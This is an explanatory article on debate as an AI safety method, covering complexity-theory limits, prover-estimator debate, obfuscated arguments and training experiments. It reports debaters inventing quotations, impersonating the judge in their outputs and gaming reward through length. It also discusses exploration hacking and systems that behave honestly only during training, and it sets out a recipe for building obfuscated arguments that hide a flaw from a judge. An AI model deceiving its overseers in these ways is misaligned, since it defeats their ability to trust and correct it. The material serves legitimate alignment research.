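Irving and colleagues stressed that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only". They didn't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

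### When the debaters run out of computing power

An honest Alice has to know how many primes have up to 100 digits. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. Bob has a similar problem, because he can't point to the false half unless he knows the true count for at least one half. Neither debater can do its part, even though the judge's task is still easy.

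Limited computing power can also give a liar an advantage. In 2018, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a computation can create private information. If Alice runs a long calculation before the debate and Bob doesn't, she can lie about the result, and he has no time to check it. Even two equally capable copies of the same model may not have done the same calculations.

Barnes and Christiano came to a similar conclusion in December 2020. Earlier that year, they had extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, using cross-examination of saved copies. NEXP contains questions where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. This suggested that debate could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it made up of steps a person could understand, even if the whole argument was too long to write out.

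Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected to have such debaters but had hoped that a trained model might represent an enormous argument compactly and unpack only the parts under dispute. They came to think this was too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

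MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a powerful wizard who may be lying, and Arthur is a king with limited time and a coin to toss. Merlin hands Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it, using the coin to choose what to look at if he likes. A question is in MA if Arthur can check proofs so that:

- when the answer is yes, some proof convinces him with a probability above 2/3
- when the answer is no, every proof convinces him with a probability below 1/3.

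Arthur can make mistakes rarer by repeating the check and taking the majority result. The important restriction is on the proof's length, because debaters running in polynomial time can write out only a proof of polynomial length. A debate therefore can't establish anything they couldn't have set out in full, though it can still save the judge from reading it all. One commenter suggested having both debaters write out complete arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. This would work only for arguments short enough to write down, so it is again limited to MA.

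Barnes and Christiano admitted that this might seem academic, but they thought it had caused serious problems in their experiments with people. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many answers without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a doctor who has seen hundreds of cases of an illness may be reasonably confident that she recognises it. A step-by-step argument for her diagnosis, however, might be very long and look nothing like the way she reached it.

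### Processes that involve chance

The halving method also works for simulations, such as predicting where a machine's parts will be after a million steps. Alice gives the state at the end and in the middle, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. But Irving and colleagues noted that this fails if the process is random.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, stepping right for heads and left for tails, and the question is where they will probably end up. Alice says 1,000 steps to the right, which has about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of happening. But however the debaters split the walk, they arrive at a single step to the right, which the judge finds plausible.

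In this case, Bob can point out that the numbers of left and right steps should be roughly equal. Irving and colleagues doubted that there is always a quantity like this that gives the liar away. They considered two other remedies:

- The question could include the result of every coin toss, so that it has one right answer. This rescues the theorem, but real debaters probably couldn't learn to predict the exact outcome, especially if small differences early on have large effects later.
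- Bob could present another plausible outcome that would lead to a different decision, which is evidence that a single simulated outcome can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a perfectly typical outcome.

They left the problem open. It also matters outside simulations, because human judgement is somewhat random. Two judges may disagree about the same sentence, and one judge may assess it differently on different days.

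### Honest debaters with a limited budget

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then at Google DeepMind, addressed both problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They asked whether an honest debater could win with about as much work as it takes to solve the task itself, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. This made the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, something they could prove mathematically.

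One example is a long contract written by an AI system. A careful expert could approve it by following a procedure with many steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is clear. Paying someone to do this for every contract used in training would cost too much.

In the simplest version of their debate, Alice claims that the procedure would approve the contract, and Bob denies it. Alice describes the state of the procedure halfway through. Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong, and they keep splitting until one step remains. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 splits. An honest debater can run the procedure on its own, so it always knows which half contains the error.

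For a procedure of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, and the debate needs the same number of human judgements however large *T* is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also extends the result, under further assumptions, to random procedures and noisy human judgement. In those cases the honest side wins significantly more often than not, though not with certainty.

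These results don't overcome the limit on debate that Barnes and Christiano described. The debaters must still be able to write out their reasoning in a form that a person could check, given enough time. In such arguments, a liar with a much bigger computer gains no advantage, because the honest debater has enough computing power to check every step. The LessWrong commenter's problem remains if Alice relies on a calculation that Bob doesn't have enough computing power to repeat.

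The proofs also assume that the debaters can look up what a human judge would say at any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that language models already know a lot about human judgement and would learn more in training. A debater that predicts people's verdicts poorly might not recognise a false step. The team's conference slides list two further open problems: liars who don't know where their own argument is flawed, and questions that people systematically get wrong. If judges share a mistaken belief, the theorem treats the mistaken answer as correct.

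In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed dropping the debate after training and using only the opening answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running debates when the system is in use, but without human judges. Users would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob found no flaw in it. This only works if Bob keeps looking for flaws without being rewarded for it.

### What if Bob can't check every step?

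Bob has less to do in a later protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her.

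If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the answer, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors.

The debaters may need to split the claim about a particular paper again. With three levels of splitting and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie in any one debate. Over about 300 debates, he would have a 99% chance of catching it, whereas the full tree of claims, with 99 branches at each level, has 970,299 endpoints.

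Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. This wasn't true of prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced in response to obfuscated arguments, because Bob's winning strategy there can depend in complicated ways on how Alice plays. Li and colleagues argue that a strategy that works against every opponent is much easier to train.

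The disadvantage is that some true claims will lose. Alice can't defend a correct proof this way if it has 99 steps and every one is essential, because a single error would ruin it. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better without assuming something about the structure of human judgement. All earlier theoretical work on debate had avoided such assumptions.

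### Does training lead to honest play?

Even if honesty is the best strategy, real debaters will only come close to playing it. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge, though they might sometimes miss an argument, but conceded that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

One reason to doubt that the argument applies to trained systems is that a debater who is losing may have reason to bluff. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight, since losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Suppose Alice will lose narrowly if she argues honestly, scoring −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If she bluffs, she has a 30% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 70% chance of scoring −1. If only winning counts, she should bluff. If her reward is the score itself, she should stay honest, because bluffing would earn her −0.64 on average, which is worse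 than −0.2. Irving and colleagues suggested using scores for this reason, but judges would then have to decide how much a debater won by.

Irving and colleagues feared that honest debaters might forget how to rebut lies, in which case training might cycle between honesty and lying. Developers can make debaters practise against older versions of themselves, but this doesn't guarantee that the cycle will stop. The first AlphaGo program trained this way, though later versions worked without it.

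The first attempts to train language models to debate didn't produce significantly more accurate judges. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first success in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to debate two-answer questions about stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend. Language-model judges were more accurate after debates between the trained models than after debates between untrained ones.

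This is evidence that practice at winning can help the judge, and it fits the finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But half the debaters had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a system give honest answers.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is closer to the original proposal. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and can give any answer. Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her answer is correct. One model learns both roles. The experimenters knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

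They tested for cycles by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through, and Bob until about 25%. After that, their results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is reassuring, but a slow cycle might not show up when the opponents come from nearby points in training.

The training didn't make Bob honest. At first he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out steps that she had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused her of misreading the question. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected them.

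*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Bob's criticisms became much longer in early runs without a length limit. He won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

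They accept a dishonest Bob because only Alice's first answer matters after training, and compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Irving and colleagues had hoped for two honest debaters, each free to choose an answer, but this version gives Bob no reward for agreeing with Alice. His behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what debaters would do if they could choose their answers.

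It is unclear how much it helps to train Bob, the critic. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debate against an untrained critic did no better than using no critic. The team also cites another group's experiment, in which adding critics improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That experiment picked the best of several responses instead of training the model, which may explain why the results differ.

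### Does debate make systems weaker?

A model may need more capacity to win a debate than to know the answer. If so, systems trained by debate will be weaker than others of the same size. Irving and colleagues gave three reasons for hope:

- Training a model to answer directly often requires additional models anyway, which the developers discard afterwards.
- Looking for objections to one's own ideas is a good way to think, so a strong model might learn to do it without debate.
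- A system whose answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use, even if it is stronger. People might prefer to wait for a safer system of the same strength.

The third is an argument for accepting the loss, and it works only if every developer is willing to wait. Irving and colleagues also worried that other developers might train powerful systems entirely in simulated environments, without slow and expensive human judgements.

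The DeepMind experiment measured the effect for one model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its highest accuracy on new problems under three kinds of training:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so debate trained a model that was clearly better than its judge. Debate was also slightly better than training without a critic, and its accuracy didn't fall later. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of Alice's solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

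Debate still did worse than rewarding correct answers, which developers can do only when they have the answers. Training was also slower, because Alice's solutions made up only half of the training data and the model had to learn in smaller steps to keep the game stable. The two roles may interfere with each other, and giving each its own model would double the memory needed. So the experiment supports the worry about training time and memory more than the worry about ability, at least for mathematics.

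### A system that is honest only in training

A system could play honestly throughout training and stop afterwards. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger assessed each proposal on four criteria. Two concerned competitiveness, namely whether developers can afford the training and whether the resulting system is capable enough. The other two were outer alignment (whether the training rewards the right behaviour) and inner alignment (whether the system actually adopts the goal behind the rewards).

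The complexity argument applies only to outer alignment. A system with a goal other than the one it was trained for may still debate honestly because it expects developers to change it if it doesn't. Developers can't detect this from the rewards alone, which is why Hubinger's version of debate includes tools for looking inside the model.

The DeepMind team tested a mild version of this problem by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution. With training, she learned to ignore it and became about as accurate as she had been without it. This shows that rewards can override an instruction that lowers the model's score. Training has much less to correct in a system that hides its goal while still earning every reward.

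Buhl sets out what developers would have to prove to rule this out. In the 2025 sketch, one copy of the AI research system gives advice but can't run code, and another runs experiments in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. Debate is meant to keep the proportion of dishonest answers below some limit, but the argument depends on several conditions that nobody has yet shown how to meet.

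The argument applies only if training brings the debaters close to the best possible play. Developers can usually expect rewards to push a model in that direction, but a model might deliberately avoid trying certain winning moves so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that would teach humans something he wants to hide. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Training would look finished because the rewards would stop rising.

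Buhl admits there is no known way to guarantee that a system isn't holding back, but suggests some tests. Developers could keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob. If he doesn't start winning much more often, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back. They could also have a trusted model try many responses and see whether any scores higher than the system's own.

Human judgements must also be reliable enough on the questions that reach a judge, and the debate rules must stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The rules in the sketch work only when small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the conclusion. For other questions, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

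Buhl would keep the system honest after training by continuing to judge its answers and actions by debate and retraining it regularly. This limits how much a system can gain by waiting for training to end. Some bad actions will still happen between rounds of retraining. A system that acts dishonestly 1% of the time would do so about 100 times in 10,000 actions, and it might choose the moments when this does the most damage. Buhl therefore restricts the argument to settings where a small number of bad actions can't cause a disaster.

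## Can a dishonest debater hide a flaw that nobody can find?

By 2020, the rules of OpenAI's human debates dealt with evasion, ambiguity and stalling, but a dishonest debater could still win with a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano reported this in December 2020, called it the obfuscated arguments problem, and said they had no fix for it.

### Two arguments that look the same

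An argument for a false conclusion is obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so long that no simple way of checking it is likely to find a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

It matters that the liar doesn't know which step is wrong, because the debaters are usually copies of one model. If the liar knew, the opponent would probably know too and could attack that step. When neither debater knows, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

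But an honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. Suppose Alice gives one, and Bob, who is lying, says it must contain a mistake that he can't find. To the judge, this looks just like a debate in which Alice is the liar, because in both cases Alice defends a long argument and Bob doubts it without naming a flaw.

Checking a few steps of a long argument barely helps the judge. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and she checks ten at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. If she began by thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one such flaw, finding ten correct steps should raise her confidence that it is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. She would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

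She does much better if the conclusion can be false only when at least 200 of the steps are wrong, because ten checks would then expose a false conclusion about 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to reveal when it fails.

An honest Alice could avoid the problem by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any mistake. But this may not be true, or Alice may not know whether it is. She may also know it only from long experience, which she can't turn into an argument.

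### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is publicly known to have found. The debaters argue about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

A computer test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test and proves that it is reliable. The liar claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

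The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false but can't say which. A debater who could always choose the half of the range containing a factor could keep halving it and find the factor after about a thousand choices, which would break a widely used kind of encryption. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it's unclear which. If the debaters keep splitting both arguments, almost every step the judge checks will be correct, whichever argument it comes from.

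Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound, while failing to find a factor would mean very little. Developers could also ban arguments that depend on factoring. In practice, though, the difference may be harder to see, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

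A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. The judge probably could for a proof this short, which is another way the example is too easy. But when the judge can check every step, the debate is unnecessary. Both sides could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgement could look for flaws.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

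Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for defending an answer that may or may not be true:

1. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure the claim is substantial enough that, if it's false, assuming it would help to support the answer.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
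5. Repeat the procedure for each part of the argument.

After enough repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions from which the answer follows easily.

Formal logic shows why the 50% is useful. Suppose the liar wants to prove a false statement F, and neither debater can settle whether another statement, A, is true. The liar makes two claims, first that A is true and second that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody can tell which.

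The liar can then defend the claim that A is true with another uncertain statement, B, and defend "if A then F" with a third, C. This produces four steps, of which only one is false:

| The facts | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B then A), then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C then (if A then F)), then (if A then F) |

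Ten rounds of splitting would produce 1,024 steps, each with the same small chance of being the false one. An honest debater who knows that F is false still has no reason to attack one step over another.

### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

People don't normally make obfuscated arguments, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could apparently build one for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which the liar's answers to smaller questions are supposed to imply the answer to the larger one. At the early forks, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to examine every claim.

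Suppose the question is whether a ball speeds up as its string winds around a thin pole, ignoring gravity and friction. It doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. The liar says that it does, just as a spinning skater speeds up by pulling in her arms, and might support this with separate claims about the ball's energy, its angular momentum and the force that the pole exerts on the string. The honest debater can briefly explain why the conclusion is wrong, but can't tell from that explanation which of the liar's claims to attack. In this simple case a physicist would soon find the error, because the string doesn't pull towards the pole's centre and so the ball's angular momentum about the centre changes. The liar has to keep splitting the argument until the error is harder to find.

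A reader of the published ball example noticed that the honest debater's probabilities reflected equal doubt about every part of the argument. Someone who knew only that the argument's conclusion was false would have given the same numbers.

Barnes and Christiano compared these trees with partial honest ones and found that the honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was written out. An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached something a judge could check. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, because nobody had worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To fix this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

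An honest expert's step-by-step argument may look nothing like the reasoning behind it, as with the doctor's diagnosis. So even if nobody would come to believe a conclusion through a particular argument, that argument may still be honest rather than obfuscated.

### What was new in 2020?

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might require an impossible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, in a way that seemed hard to tell from honest play. A dishonest debater might therefore have a fairly general strategy for exploiting this weakness, even on questions that aren't about a hard computation such as factoring.

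The evidence that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw that nobody can find is suggestive but thin. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically, so the finding depends heavily on one group of debaters failing to find mistakes in one set of physics problems. The reader was also told that AI systems might be better at this tactic than people, so even a failure by human liars wouldn't be very reassuring.

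Amplification has the same problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. If a person asks a model, for each of a million ranges, whether RSA-2048 has a factor in that range, a model that always answers "no" will almost always be right, but the person will wrongly conclude that the number is prime. A bad way of splitting up a question can look the same as a good one that leads to a true answer, unless someone examines the whole tree of subquestions.

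One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist might only be able to say that, after working on many similar problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. An expert's suspicion doesn't help if the expert can't explain it to the judge.

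Another commenter doubted that most real bad arguments are of this kind, because people with opposed worldviews reject each other's assumptions and so would never get as far as comparing proofs step by step. This describes many human disputes reasonably well, but two copies of one model should share most of their assumptions. They can still reach the situation Barnes and Christiano described, where both know the truth and neither can show it.

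The physicist's feeling comes from seeing patterns in data, and debate is bad at drawing out that kind of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could address this by looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or by finding a way to trust what models learn from data without checking each conclusion by debate.

They had been working on the latter through an approach called "learning the prior", which others call imitative generalisation. Roughly, developers would search for a written set of background beliefs that people find plausible and that predicts the training data well. People, or models imitating them, could then use those beliefs to answer new questions. Barnes and Christiano expected theory and machine-learning experiments to be more useful for this than further debates between people.

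### Catching a liar with a question of one's own

Brown-Cohen and Irving returned to the problem in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). Doubly-efficient debate, their earlier method with Piliouras, required debaters to write out an argument that a person could check in full. That argument might be much longer than an AI system's own reasoning.

Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps and explains only the one that Bob disputes, she writes about 2,000.

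This shortcut fails when Alice includes steps she doesn't know how to answer. She can write down guesses, and if exactly one of them is wrong, Bob may have to check all 1,000 to find it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. He makes up a similar question whose answer he secretly knows, and puts it to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks about the factors of the result. If the copy can't answer, Bob may continue the debate with his own question, where he has the advantage. If it can, he has to dispute a step in Alice's original argument.

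The test requires Bob to create questions that he secretly knows the answers to and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. This is easy for some problems and apparently impossible for others. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose an input, hash it and give Alice the output. But if the output has to have a fixed form, as in the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, Bob can't create a solved example any more easily than he can solve the puzzle.

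In the comments, a reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if someone could show Bob's question to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption usefully.

Another commenter wondered whether obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances, because a liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may usually be hard. The reply suggested that weak versions are common. If someone asks for the best design, Alice can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that more work would uncover a better one. Bob can expose this with more computing time. Factoring is much worse because a searcher has essentially nothing to show until a factor turns up, so somewhat more time doesn't help.

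### Letting the opponent be unsure

A year later, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of her claims is to be true. For a yes-or-no question, the debate works roughly like this:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that she is more likely to receive the more Bob agrees with her.
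2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The score depends on what these new probabilities imply about the larger claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If they differ in the opposite direction, she loses points.
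5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. The human judge decides the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. In earlier versions, Bob had to choose the faulty subclaim. In this version, Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither debater can find a flaw.

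Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. His figures are consistent. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge decides it. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and Alice gains 0.1. The other time, it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

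0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She would do no better by saying that 90% is too high. The obfuscation that used to protect her now stops her from winning.

If Bob starts with a lie, he must either keep lying until the judge decides the last subclaim or change his story along the way. An honest Alice knows the right answers, so she can predict which way he will change it. The stakes rise quickly enough that what she gains from this prediction outweighs anything she lost earlier.

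### What the proof guarantees

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the proof. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Let *d* be the depth of the debate and *ρ* a number that measures how sensitive Alice's conclusions are to errors in her subclaims. If she answers honestly, knows the answers to all her subclaims and keeps her argument within that limit, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If she is right on only a fraction *P* of the questions, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

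*P*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Each wrong answer therefore lowers the limit on her reward. These amounts are small. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256.

Bob's extra work stays manageable only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time. For *q* subclaims, the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), because he has to consider every combination of true and false. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

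The theorem also proves that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability, then keeps correcting him wherever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. The finished Bob is efficient because he needs few corrections, but making them requires the right answers, which could take exponentially long to compute. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would produce him.

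### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

A step in Alice's argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority would be enough, *ρ* is about 4. If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *q*, because the small chances of error can add up.

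Suppose Bob is the dishonest debater and Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false but that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Although he is completely wrong about the conclusion, his estimate for each step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice can't point to any step where he is wrong by much.

Suppose Alice now has the long honest argument that Barnes and Christiano couldn't distinguish from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate can't distinguish them either, and it rejects both. That is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If no stable argument exists, neither a liar nor an honest debater can expect to gain.

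They compare Alice to a programmer who submits one enormous function. It probably contains bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where. Under the new rules, the reviewer can assign low probabilities to the claims that the function works. The programmer must then provide enough tests that the code would probably still be right even if one or two were misleading.

Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that Alice can always make a stable argument if she has enough independent pieces of evidence. The method comes from John von Neumann, who used majority votes to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. However, a person would have to judge whether the evidence is independent. Ten news reports that repeat the same press release don't support a claim much better than a single report does.

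Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might have a computer verify the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for claims based on experiments or other uncertain evidence. This would work only if most important questions divide neatly into the two kinds.

Cleverer rules alone probably won't remove the restriction, because Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better without assumptions about human judgement. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory have got past similar limits by examining how a procedure works internally. Li and colleagues thought this was implausible for human judgement, because nobody can read the "code" behind it.

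### Did the new protocol solve the problem?

Barnes was impressed by the proof, but she wrote in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the paper's title was a bit misleading and expected the title to change. The July 2026 version still has it, though the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

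Jacob Pfau, a coauthor of Buhl's safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He asked whether she had already known that obfuscation threatened only debate's ability to accept true answers, or whether she thought Bob would need too much computation in practice. Barnes replied that she had always thought the difficulty was accepting true answers. The question in 2020 had been how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated would be enough to stop liars. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the original examples.

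That seems right about the physics problems, if the honest arguments had to be long chains of essential steps. But unlike a rule that rejects every long argument, the protocol accepts long arguments when they are stable and gives debaters a reason to look for stable ones.

Barnes still saw two hopes, one of which was that obfuscation might be rare in practice. She conceded that her 2020 recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics. They might have won with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. But she also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation, and so may have no compact argument that its translation is correct.

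Her other hope was a protocol for recognising when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible, even when its proof is long. If a judge could verify that the debaters have this ability, their failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that there isn't one. People could then trust some long and unstable arguments, but the protocol wouldn't help with knowledge that can't be supported by any argument people can understand.

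Irving agreed with her. He acknowledged another limit when a commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. The proof assumes that both debaters can use the same heuristics, as copies of one model could. Irving wrote that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### An attempt to train it

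Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this protocol, but failed. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. A stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claim by majority vote over several checks.

The prover and estimator began as copies of the same one-billion-parameter model. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The estimator learned every round from the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, while the prover learned only every fifth round.

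Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters gave similarly poor results. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

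In a sample debate, the prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator put its probabilities near 50%, even though it could see the passage. The stronger model's verdicts were also noisy. Guan and Hou argue that these failures reinforced one another, because a vague subclaim is harder to judge and both models learn less from an unreliable verdict.

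They interpret the result as a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what models can learn from this kind of training. That may be true, but their evidence is weak. They say the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the flat measurements suggest that the prover learned very little. They also don't report how the protocol compared with the two simpler methods they chose as baselines.

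The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation, and they didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover was hiding any. They don't regard their results as a refutation of the protocol. They suggest training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and testing it against hidden flaws only after the models have learned to play.

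### Have AI debaters used obfuscated arguments?

No published experiment seems to have shown AI debaters hiding a flaw this way, but no large experiment seems to have tested for it either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the judge's ratings with known answers to mathematics problems. This can show that a wrong solution fooled the judge, but it can't by itself show whether the critic knew the solution was wrong and couldn't find the error, which distinguishes an obfuscated argument from an ordinary mistake.

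Irving wrote in 2025 that researchers had neglected the problem because the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect it. He hoped to run more debates between people and build sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscation.

Pfau suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. The dishonest debater could present a different proof that is correct. The honest debater would then have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, the kind of knowledge that Barnes and Christiano had found hardest to defend.

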